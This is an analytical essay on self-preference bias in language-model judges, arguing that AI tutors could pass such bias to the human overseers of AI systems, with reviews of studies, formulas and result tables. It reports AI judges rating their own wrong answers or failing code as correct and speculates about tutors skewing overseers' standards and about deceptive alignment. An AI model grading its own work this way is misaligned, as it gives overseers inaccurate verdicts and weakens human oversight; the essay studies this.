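# Self-preference bias in AI evaluators as a warning for AI tutors

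## The worry about AI tutors, stated as an argument

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to score its own writing higher than it deserves. Researchers know it mainly as a measurement problem, because developers use language models to grade other language models. It may also matter for education, because language models now teach people, some of whom may later have to decide whether an AI system is safe. A tutor biased toward AI work could pass that bias on to them.

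### Judges, tutors and overseers

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples.

The same program becomes an *AI judge* when someone asks it to score a text or choose the better of two. The judge receives the question, the answer or answers, and grading instructions. An AI judge costs far less than human graders, but its scores can mislead. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports experiments on an AI tutor in which language models played the learners and also graded the tutoring. The paper notes as a limitation that the judge may have rewarded surface markers, such as inclusive language, rather than real engagement with the learner.

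An *AI tutor* is a language model that teaches a person by explaining, picking examples, setting tasks and giving feedback. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK classroom trial in which human tutors supervised a model called LearnLM and could override it. One tutor did so when students became frustrated. Students who had worked with the model on one unit got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students whose human tutor had no AI help, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

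One product can include both an AI tutor and an AI judge. *We started Lens Academy*, a post by the team behind a free course on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes a tutor that asks students to explain an idea in their own words and then helps them refine the answer. AI also marks the tests. The first cohort had 20 students, and the team wants to reach millions at a marginal cost of under $10 per student. The course is an introduction, far short of expert training.

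Those experts would work in *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell when they do not. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts this work by how easily AI can take it over. Running a known method on a new model is easy to specify and check. It is much harder to define "deceptive alignment" (good behavior that hides different goals) precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing, or to decide whether a line of research is worth pursuing. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the well-specified work within a year, and human judgment on the open questions to remain the bottleneck for at least 18 months. That judgment is a large part of what makes an alignment expert valuable, and there is no set of known correct answers to teach it from.

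An *overseer* is a person who must decide whether an AI system's work or behavior is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes people trained to take over control from a system and experts who assess single outputs. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", since people's ratings and decisions shape how developers train models and filter their data. A reader commenting on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason why this is hard to change. Progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective quantities such as revenue, whereas only human judgment, which may be faulty, can evaluate alignment. This claim is somewhat too strong, because an experimenter can plant a flaw and see who finds it, but it does seem right about large questions,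 such as whether a new system is safe to release.

The amount of work awaiting such judgment has grown quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, though a human still supervises and approves that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which collects these figures, argues that approval means nothing when the person giving it does not understand the work.

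### Training the experts later

Few people can do this kind of oversight well, and a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. One tempting answer is to treat the shortage as temporary and wait until AI is capable enough to teach new alignment experts quickly and in any number.

Nobody appears to have published exactly that proposal. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) comes closest, proposing that models teach people about the models themselves. In a long conversation, the model would track what the person knows and misunderstands, and would offer explanations without being asked. The purpose is to stop human understanding from falling further behind. One example extends earlier work in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.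 In the paper's version, a language model would find out what a player can almost do, design puzzles for that gap and explain the new idea in steps.

*Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short post, uses the name "AI pedagogy" for tutoring by a model on tasks where it outperforms people. It also turns to chess, because suitable tasks are hard to find. Chess is a low-risk place to try this because a player who has absorbed a bad idea from the tutor can discover the mistake by losing games. An alignment researcher who has absorbed a bad idea about what makes a safety argument convincing may get no such signal for years.

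A better-known plan is to have AI do the research itself. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a post from early 2025, calls this the main plan of many AI companies and discusses how the biases of human graders might enter the AI that they train. The worry about tutors is that an AI's biases might enter the people it trains. A comment under the post *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that even automated research needs people who can recognize good work, and that we are more likely to know what to look for if we are good at alignment ourselves. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that people cannot always leave the challenges of very advanced AI to future AI systems. Training experts later would supply people who can recognize good work, provided that their tutor taught them to look for the right things.

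### The four premises

The case for doubting that it would runs as follows.

1. AI judges favor AI work beyond its merit.
2. A tutor judges constantly as it teaches, so the leaning enters its teaching.
3. Learners keep their teacher's standards when they work alone.
4. Overseers who hold those standards will pass flawed AI work.

If all four hold, the human check on AI partly repeats AI's own opinion.

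Suppose an AI tutor is teaching a trainee to assess safety arguments, the written cases developers make for why a system is safe enough to use. The tutor shows her an example answer written by a language model, chosen over a human one that is more careful about what could go wrong. It then praises her drafts more as they come to resemble the example. A year later, working without the tutor, she reviews an AI-written safety argument with a gap in it. Although she has lacked neither knowledge nor effort at any stage, she approves it because it has the form she learned to regard as good work.

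The argument is a conjecture, and it depends on every step being true. A tutor might grade with a bias and still teach well, for instance by using examples chosen by human experts. Learners might learn the subject without retaining the tutor's preferences. Each step may also pass on only part of the bias, so a clear bias in the judge could become negligible in the overseer. If the trainee goes on to oversee a different developer's system, the argument also requires the tutor's preference to extend beyond its own outputs to other models' work.

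### What would count as evidence

Evidence for premise 1, that judges favor AI work beyond its merit, has to include a measure of merit, because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written the better ones. That measure has to be independent of the opinion of that model or a related one, as a checked proof or the outcome of an experiment is. The informative cases are those where the judge's own answer is worse by such a measure. The size of the preference in those cases matters more here than how often judges choose their own answers overall.

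Testing premise 2 requires observing a model teach, because picking the better of two answers is a narrower task than helping a student revise a draft. An experimenter would have to give the tutor unlabeled AI-written and human-written work of equal quality, then compare what it praises, what it corrects and which pieces it holds up as examples.

Premise 3, that learners keep the standards, has to be tested after the tutor has gone, which studies of tutoring do not always do. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) discusses a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The test came straight after the lessons, so the trial could not show whether the gains lasted, and the paper recommends that researchers check this once the tutor is no longer there. A test for lasting bias must also include cases where the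 tutor's standard and the outside standard disagree, because in all other cases learners with and without the tutor's bias would give the same answer.

A test that Kim and colleagues suggest shows how easily this could go wrong. To find out whether a person understands a model's notion of a good response, they would ask the person to predict how the model would rate new examples. The person might have learned, for instance, that the model rates flowery language highly. This is a sensible test of understanding the model, and someone who can predict a model's preferences may be better able to discount them. But if the test were used to qualify overseers, which Kim and colleagues do not propose, a person who had completely adopted the model's preferences would get full marks.

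Testing premise 4 would require overseers to review AI output with known flaws, including the subtle errors that automated alignment research may contain. The test would compare the share of flaws caught by people who had learned from an AI tutor with the share caught by equally skilled people who had learned in some other way.

Shi and colleagues have measured something close to this last quantity, though for AI help during the task rather than AI teaching. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets on matters an overseer might face, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe, and collected answers from 416 people recruited through an online platform. They grouped answers into committees of three and used the most common answer in each. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often failed on different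 ones. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions.

Those are the questions on which a human check can add something. Write A = 1 when the model is right and H = 1 when the committee is right. The number to watch is then

q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0),

the chance that the people are right given that the model is wrong. Without help it was 36.7%. When Sonnet gave the raters three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order, it was 20.6%. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, the share of all questions on which people could correct it shrank from 12.7% to about 7%. A correct answer on the list did not help much: on the questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters' picks from the list were the right one.

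In the other form of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and usually filled in the answers. With this help, q₀ was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help, but the committees' overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have called the help a success. An AI tutor could likewise produce graduates who score better on an ordinary exam but catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

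These were observational comparisons between conditions, as Shi and colleagues note, and the raters were not alignment experts. The AI's suggestions were also on the screen while people answered, so the figures don't show whether people would keep missing the same errors once the help ended. People's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated with each other at 0.60, so a person is a more independent check than a second model. Training that moved people's standards toward a model's would reduce that independence.

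*Confirmation bias* (2025) studies a situation closer to instruction. Participants searched online to verify long answers by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and one group received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate GPT-4's claims. But this too is help with the task at hand. A non-exhaustive search found no work that states the four premises together or tests them as a chain, though someone may have made the argument in other words.

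### Dependence and deception

One of two more familiar worries about learning from AI is that people come to depend on it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Dependence shows when the AI is taken away and the person cannot do the work. The four-premise argument instead concerns people who can do the work alone but do it by a skewed standard.

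The remedies differ accordingly. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors, much as in a thesis defense, without using AI to produce their answers. If they fail, development would stop. Such an audit should expose dependence, but a researcher who understood every part of the work could easily pass even if she had approved it because it read like the AI-written examples from her training.

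The argument does not require the tutor to deceive its students on purpose, which is the other familiar worry. A tutor could give its students the same verdicts it would give anyone else, and so pass a test for lying, even if those verdicts consistently favored AI work. Kim and colleagues accept that their own method relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for one that deceives successfully. For high-stakes cases, they think methods that examine a model's internal workings may fit better.

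## When a judge's preference for its own work is a bias

Premise 1 is about AI work in general, but most of the evidence is about language models judging their own text. A model's text may actually be the better one, so how often the model votes for itself isn't enough to show whether it is biased.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own output over someone else's. It is deserved when an outside standard, such as an answer key, ranks the judge's output higher, and undeserved when the standard ranks it lower. Some papers call these "legitimate" and "harmful" self-preference. When the two outputs are equally good, a fair judge would choose its own about half the time, so choosing its own much more often than that is also evidence of bias.

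*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text. In this sense, a model can favor its own text without being able to recognize it as its own.

### The news summary experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that came with human-written summaries. Each model then saw two summaries of one article, its own and another, and had to choose the better one. In a separate prompt, it had to identify the one it had written.

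When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 89%. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models favored their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

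The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training in recognizing their own work. Summaries of 500 articles were enough to raise both models' accuracy above 90%. Their preference for their own summaries rose with recognition, roughly in a straight line, and training on one dataset carried over to the other. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, fell on the same line. These results fit the idea that recognition causes preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it.

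They also acknowledge a larger gap in that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. Their evidence that some of the preference was undeserved is indirect. Suppose GPT-4 puts the chance that its summary is better than GPT-3.5's at 70%, while GPT-3.5 puts the chance that its own is better at 60%. These add up to 130%, so at least one model must be overrating itself. In the experiment, the figures for such pairs did add up to more than 100%.

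The two models may simply have had different tastes, however. A model that values detail will write detailed summaries and reward detail in anyone else's, so it would favor its own work even if authorship made no difference to its verdicts. This confounds measurements of self-preference, but it may not reassure a student, because a tutor could teach her its taste just as easily as it could teach her to admire its own writing.

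### Deserved and undeserved votes

The obvious remedy is to use tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed rivals on math problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. An answer key or a set of software tests determined which answers were correct.

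Most of the self-preference in the strongest models was justified. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. Models that were better at solving a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on the math problems and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. The 97% and the 86% can both be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 comparisons the model is right in 960 and the rival in 40. If the model votes for itself in 950 of the 960 and in 34 of the 40, then nearly 97% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it has rejected a correct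 rival 85% of the time, and catching errors like those 34 is most of an overseer's job.

A formula in Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how the two kinds of vote combine. It uses three quantities, here under simpler names:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- U is the judge's average probability of voting for itself when its answer is worse (undeserved).
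- D is the same probability when its answer is better (deserved).

The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is Acc × D + (1 − Acc) × U. A judge that knew the right verdict every time would vote for itself at the rate Acc. Subtracting Acc from the overall rate gives the bias:

bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − D)

The first term is the undeserved credit that the judge gives its own work, and the second is the deserved credit that it fails to give.

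Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer 80% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. Then Acc = 0.6, D = 0.8 and U = 0.5, and the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. This is the difference between how often the judge picks its own answer (68%) and how often that answer is better (60%).

An overall bias of 8 percentage points understates how often this judge is wrong, because it is the difference between two kinds of error. Anyone who learns from the verdicts is exposed to both kinds, which together affect 20% + 12% = 32% of comparisons. If U were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two kinds would be equally common and the measured bias would be zero, but 24% of the verdicts would still be wrong.

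The formula also gives odd results for a judge that can't tell which answer is better and flips a coin. U and D are then both 0.5, so the bias is 0.5 − Acc. The judge appears to favor itself by 20 points if its own answers are better 30% of the time, and to be biased against itself by 20 points if they are better 70% of the time, even though authorship has no effect on its choices.

For this reason Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues concentrate on U, which is how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. But a judge that flipped a coin would have a U of 50%, so even a high U doesn't establish favoritism. U only includes cases where the judge failed at the task, and a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognize the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who can't solve an exam problem unaided and may guess or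 follow superficial cues on a multiple-choice version.

### Replacing the author of the bad answer

To separate favoritism from difficulty, Roytburg and colleagues compare each vote with one where the judge has no answer of its own to favor.

1. They take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
2. They look for another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the rival's.
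3. They put that model's answer in the place of the judge's own and ask the judge to compare it with the same rival answer.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first. If several models failed on the question, they use the average over all of them.

The question is as hard as before, and the correct vote is still for the rival. Self-preference is only the extra support the judge gives its own answer compared with the substitute. If it supports both equally, there is no sign that authorship affected the vote.

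The researchers applied this control to four earlier lines of work, including the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported remained. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

That average covers very different cases. The third column below follows from the other two figures by subtraction. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, MATH500 is a set of 500 math problems, and CNN/DailyMail is one of the two news datasets.

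| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The three judges on MMLU were about equally bad at rejecting another model's wrong answer, but they differed in how they treated their own. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 62.0% of cases. It would have chosen any similar wrong answer in about 43% of cases, and subtracting these lowers its apparent self-preference to 19.3%.

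The small Qwen model voted for wrong answers about half the time, as random guessing would, regardless of who wrote them. GPT-4 was more lenient toward other models' weak summaries than toward its own. This reverses the earlier finding on the same dataset, where GPT-4 had been a prominent example of self-preference, but it is less secure than the MMLU results. The judgment of which summaries were worse came from GPT-5, another AI judge from the same developer as GPT-4. The substitute summaries also came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have lost to the rival by less than GPT-4's did.

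The main reason one might doubt the method is the quality of the substitutes. A substitute only has to do worse than the rival, as the judge did, which is a loose match, and on some tasks few questions were left to match. Qwen2.5-72B's result on MMLU comes from 50 questions and its result on MATH500 from 20. Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in two ways, first keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only substitutes from models with similar overall accuracy. Both versions gave results consistent with the main one, though with more statistical noise.

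The control also subtracts some things that matter for the worry about tutors. If the judge and the other model make the same error, the judge will vote for the wrong answer whichever of them wrote it, and the excess will be zero. That zero is correct, because authorship made no difference, but the judge is still wrong, possibly very often. The substitute is also AI-written, so a general preference for AI text would mostly cancel out. The 10.4% is therefore an estimate of how much extra support a judge gives to its own answers in particular, not an upper limit on premise 1.

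### Whether more capable models are fairer

Chen and colleagues found that the stronger models among their 11 were more likely to stand by their own wrong answers. Some of that trend survives the control. On MMLU, the excess in the Qwen2.5 series rises with every step in size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Excess on MMLU, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 173 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 111 |
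| 14 | 12.9 | 70 |
| 32 | 17.1 | 66 |
| 72 | 19.3 | 50 |

The larger models made fewer mistakes but showed a stronger preference for the mistakes they did make. This pattern is much less consistent in math and programming, and all the models are from 2024.

Evidence from 2026 on newer models shows no such neat trend. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. To find these pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with their equals, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, each model also compared equally good answers by two other models,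 and the researchers counted how often it chose the one they had designated in advance in both orders.

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at judging was clearly related to its fairness. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model both told a clearly better answer from a worse one 82% of the time, but the older version was nearly neutral, at 2.4 points, while the newer one favored itself by 22.6 points.

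These figures rely on a weak test of whether two answers are equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than the 0.25 points that separates "equal" from "unequal". Human experts, working on deliberately difficult cases, agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to remove general preferences for a style, but either of two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline mostly reflects how often the judge sticks to a choice when the order changes. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still count as favoring itself, so some of the 30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat may reflect a general preference for its style.

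Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a firmer standard. They asked 12 judges whether programs would pass given tests, which can be checked by running the programs. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, the best score. Yet when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right in 95% of its verdicts, the ratio was only 1.78.

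The general difficulty of the problems explains at most part of the effect. GPT-5 may fail only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot its mistakes, so Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often the 12 judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The easiest group had no cases from GPT-5 to measure.

The rest isn't necessarily favoritism. GPT-5 presumably wrote its faulty programs because it had overlooked something, and it may well overlook the same thing when it checks them. The average difficulty for 12 judges doesn't capture what is difficult for GPT-5 in particular. A closer test would give GPT-5 another model's program with the same fault. Until someone does this, the factor of 20 is best read as a measure of how badly a model can do at catching its own errors, for whatever reason, even when it is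 excellent at catching other models' errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in everyday conversation in one study and was somewhat lenient with its own code in the other. The studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that any description of a model as biased or fair should name the task.

The newest judges in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave them material with no writing style to recognize. Each of ten models chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story requirements, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. At first, GPT-5.5 seemed to favor itself by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. But other judges also tended to rate the strong selections highly. Once the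 researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that mostly used two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was only 0.003 points.

The preference came back when the researchers labeled each selection with its supposed source. The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the first label. The effect was similar for full research proposals, which are closer to what an alignment trainee might write. The label raised their overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and raised their scores for novelty and excitement, but slightly lowered their score for feasibility.

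A tutor would often have the equivalent of such a label, because a long conversation shows which explanations and model answers are its own and which attempts are the student's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models are most lenient toward work they have just produced. A model that shows no self-preference in a blind comparison could therefore still show it when comparing a student's draft with an example it wrote ten minutes earlier. Chae and colleagues did not test teaching, so this is an inference from their result.

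The 2026 results give little reason to expect self-preference to disappear as models improve, but they also don't show that it must grow. More capable judges have fewer occasions for it. A judge with Acc = 0.9 and U = 0.8 gives itself undeserved credit in 8% of comparisons, while one with Acc = 0.6 and U = 0.5 does so in 20%. The stronger judge would do less damage overall, but it would be much harder to correct on the questions it gets wrong.

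### What reaches the student

When a developer is choosing a judge to rank models, it matters a great deal whether a wrong verdict comes from favoritism or uncertainty. Favoritism skews the ranking in a particular direction, and the developer can often avoid it by using a different judge. But a student learns from the verdict and explanation she sees, whatever their cause.

The Qwen2.5-72B figures give a rough idea of the proportions. Imagine ten questions on which this model, acting as a tutor, holds a wrong view. On each one, a student's correct answer is up against a wrong answer. If the tutor wrote the wrong answer, it will prefer that answer to the student's about six times. If another model wrote it, the tutor will still do so about four times. Removing every trace of self-preference would spare the student two bad lessons out of six. (The figures come from multiple-choice questions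 and from a model that is now old, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.)

The remaining four could be of two kinds. The tutor may be guessing, in which case it might reverse itself when the student asks again or reorders the answers, and a student who notices will be warned. Or the tutor may be consistently wrong, in which case it will give every student the same verdict each time, with similar reasons. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were about as uncertain about another model's bad answer as about their own, which suggests a good deal of guessing. But an average vote of 43% can come from guessing on every question or from consistent votes on 43% of them.

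The open questions of alignment research have no answer key, so nobody can calculate Acc, U or D for the tutor on them. If the tutor is wrong about such a question, it may pass every test for favoritism and prefer the student's essay to its own whenever hers argues the same mistake better. It could still leave her believing the mistake.

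## Own outputs, related models' outputs and AI writing in general

The bias of a judge that favors text like its own may be narrow or broad. *Self-preference* is a bias toward text the judge wrote itself. *Family preference* extends to related models, usually those from the same developer. *General AI preference* is a bias toward text by any language model over text by people.

A general preference for AI writing matters most for tutoring, because the tutor and the system that needs overseeing may come from different developers. Suppose a trainee picks up Claude's taste in writing and later reviews a safety argument written by Gemini. She will judge the argument more favorably if Claude favors AI writing in general, while a preference for only Claude's own writing may have little effect on her review. A preference for related models' outputs would be enough to bias her in a narrower case,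 where she takes a job with the tutor's developer and reviews its next model.

The line between related and unrelated models is blurry. Pombal and colleagues count models as one family when they belong to the same series, such as the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data and sometimes train one model on another's output.

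An experiment can detect a general preference for AI work only if it includes human work, because the control that substitutes another model's answer cancels that preference out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time, another model's wrong answers 58% of the time and a person's equally wrong answers 40% of the time. The control would show an excess of 2 points, although the judge favors AI work over human work by about 20 points.

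Adding more AI judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 responses by medical AI systems. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses as appropriate, and every AI judge accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. The gap was smaller against the most lenient clinician. The sample had no human-written responses, so the judges may have been lenient in general rather than biased toward AI writing, but their agreement with each other didn't show that they were right.

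### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human writing directly in *AI–AI bias*. They collected 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models then wrote their own descriptions of the same items. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that. For the papers, the model read the full text without the abstract and wrote an abstract about as long as the original. For the films, it had only the title and year.

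Models then saw both descriptions, in both orders, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Nobody asked them which text was better written. Since both texts described the same thing, a judge that ignored how they were written would have chosen the AI's version about half the time.

AI descriptions might contain real signs of quality, so 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The last column is the difference between the models' rate and theirs.

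| Author of the AI text | Item | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people chose GPT-4's text as a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference for it is deserved. For products, people preferred the human listings, while models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. For papers, which are much closer to what an alignment trainee would read, people also leaned toward GPT-4's version, and the models' preference was only modestly stronger.

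The gap may be even smaller than it looks. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the raw counts for papers. People chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The reported human rate of 60% includes the undecided answers in the total, whereas the models' rates leave out their unclear answers. Without the undecided answers, the human rate is 65%, compared with 77% when GPT-4 was the judge. With so few raters, a gap of 12 points is weak evidence, and *AI AI Bias* called the result for papers inconclusive. It reported discrimination only for products, where the human rate at that stage was 28%.

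Order effects, by contrast, can make a strong preference for AI text look weak. When judging films, GPT-4 picked whichever came first 73% of the time. A hypothetical judge that picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of the rest, would choose the AI text only 58% of the time across both orders.

The 2024 version also reports how often each judge chose products with the listing GPT-4 wrote from the feature list, which helps show how far the preference extends.

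| Judge | Chose GPT-4's listing over the human one |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 95% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-4B (Alibaba) | 53% |

GPT-4 chose its own listings no more often than Meta's model chose them, and Mistral's model chose them even more often, so this can't be self-preference. It isn't a uniform preference for AI text either, since GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's listings only 62% of the time and the smallest judge in the table showed almost no preference. The judges seem to have favored some quality that was stronger in GPT-4's writing than in GPT-3.5's. All of these judges are old models now, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026.

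### Resumes

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025, revised June 2026), Xu, Li and Jiang ran a larger test with somewhat newer models. They started from 2,245 real resumes that people wrote before language models were in wide use. Each resume opens with a short summary of the candidate. A model read the rest of the resume and wrote a new summary, within a word range typical of the human ones. The same model then chose between its summary and the person's.

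Xu and colleagues found that eight of nine models favored their own summaries over human ones. They measured this preference as the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human text. When they controlled statistically for quality, the five larger models whose results they highlight scored between 67 and 82 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest score, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100.

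The controls, which include length, word types, emotional tone and overlap with the rest of the resume, are only proxies for a summary's quality. Xu and colleagues therefore also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each still tended to choose its own summary when the people thought the human one was better. The benchmark is noisy because three people judged each comparison, but this evidence is more convincing than the regression.

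The results were very different when both summaries came from models. Without controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points and over Llama's by 69. With the controls, these leads shrank to 12 and 15.5 points. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, with or without the controls. Relative to the human raters, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

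GPT-4o ranked DeepSeek's text above its own, and its own far above a person's. It would presumably also rank DeepSeek's text above a person's, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this. If so, most of what looks like self-preference in comparisons with human writers is a general preference for AI writing.

The researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to see how this bias could affect applicants. A model chose four finalists from ten resumes, five with human summaries and five with its own summaries of the same candidates. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

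### Relatives

Family preference has received less attention, but a recent medical study allows a rough estimate. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that practicing doctors submitted. There were two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one.

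For each answer, the researchers computed

bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the author's own model),

where rank 1 is best. If the other judges put an answer in fifth place on average and its author puts it third, the bias is 2. The answer is the same in both terms, so a model gets no penalty for writing well. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight did so, by amounts from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

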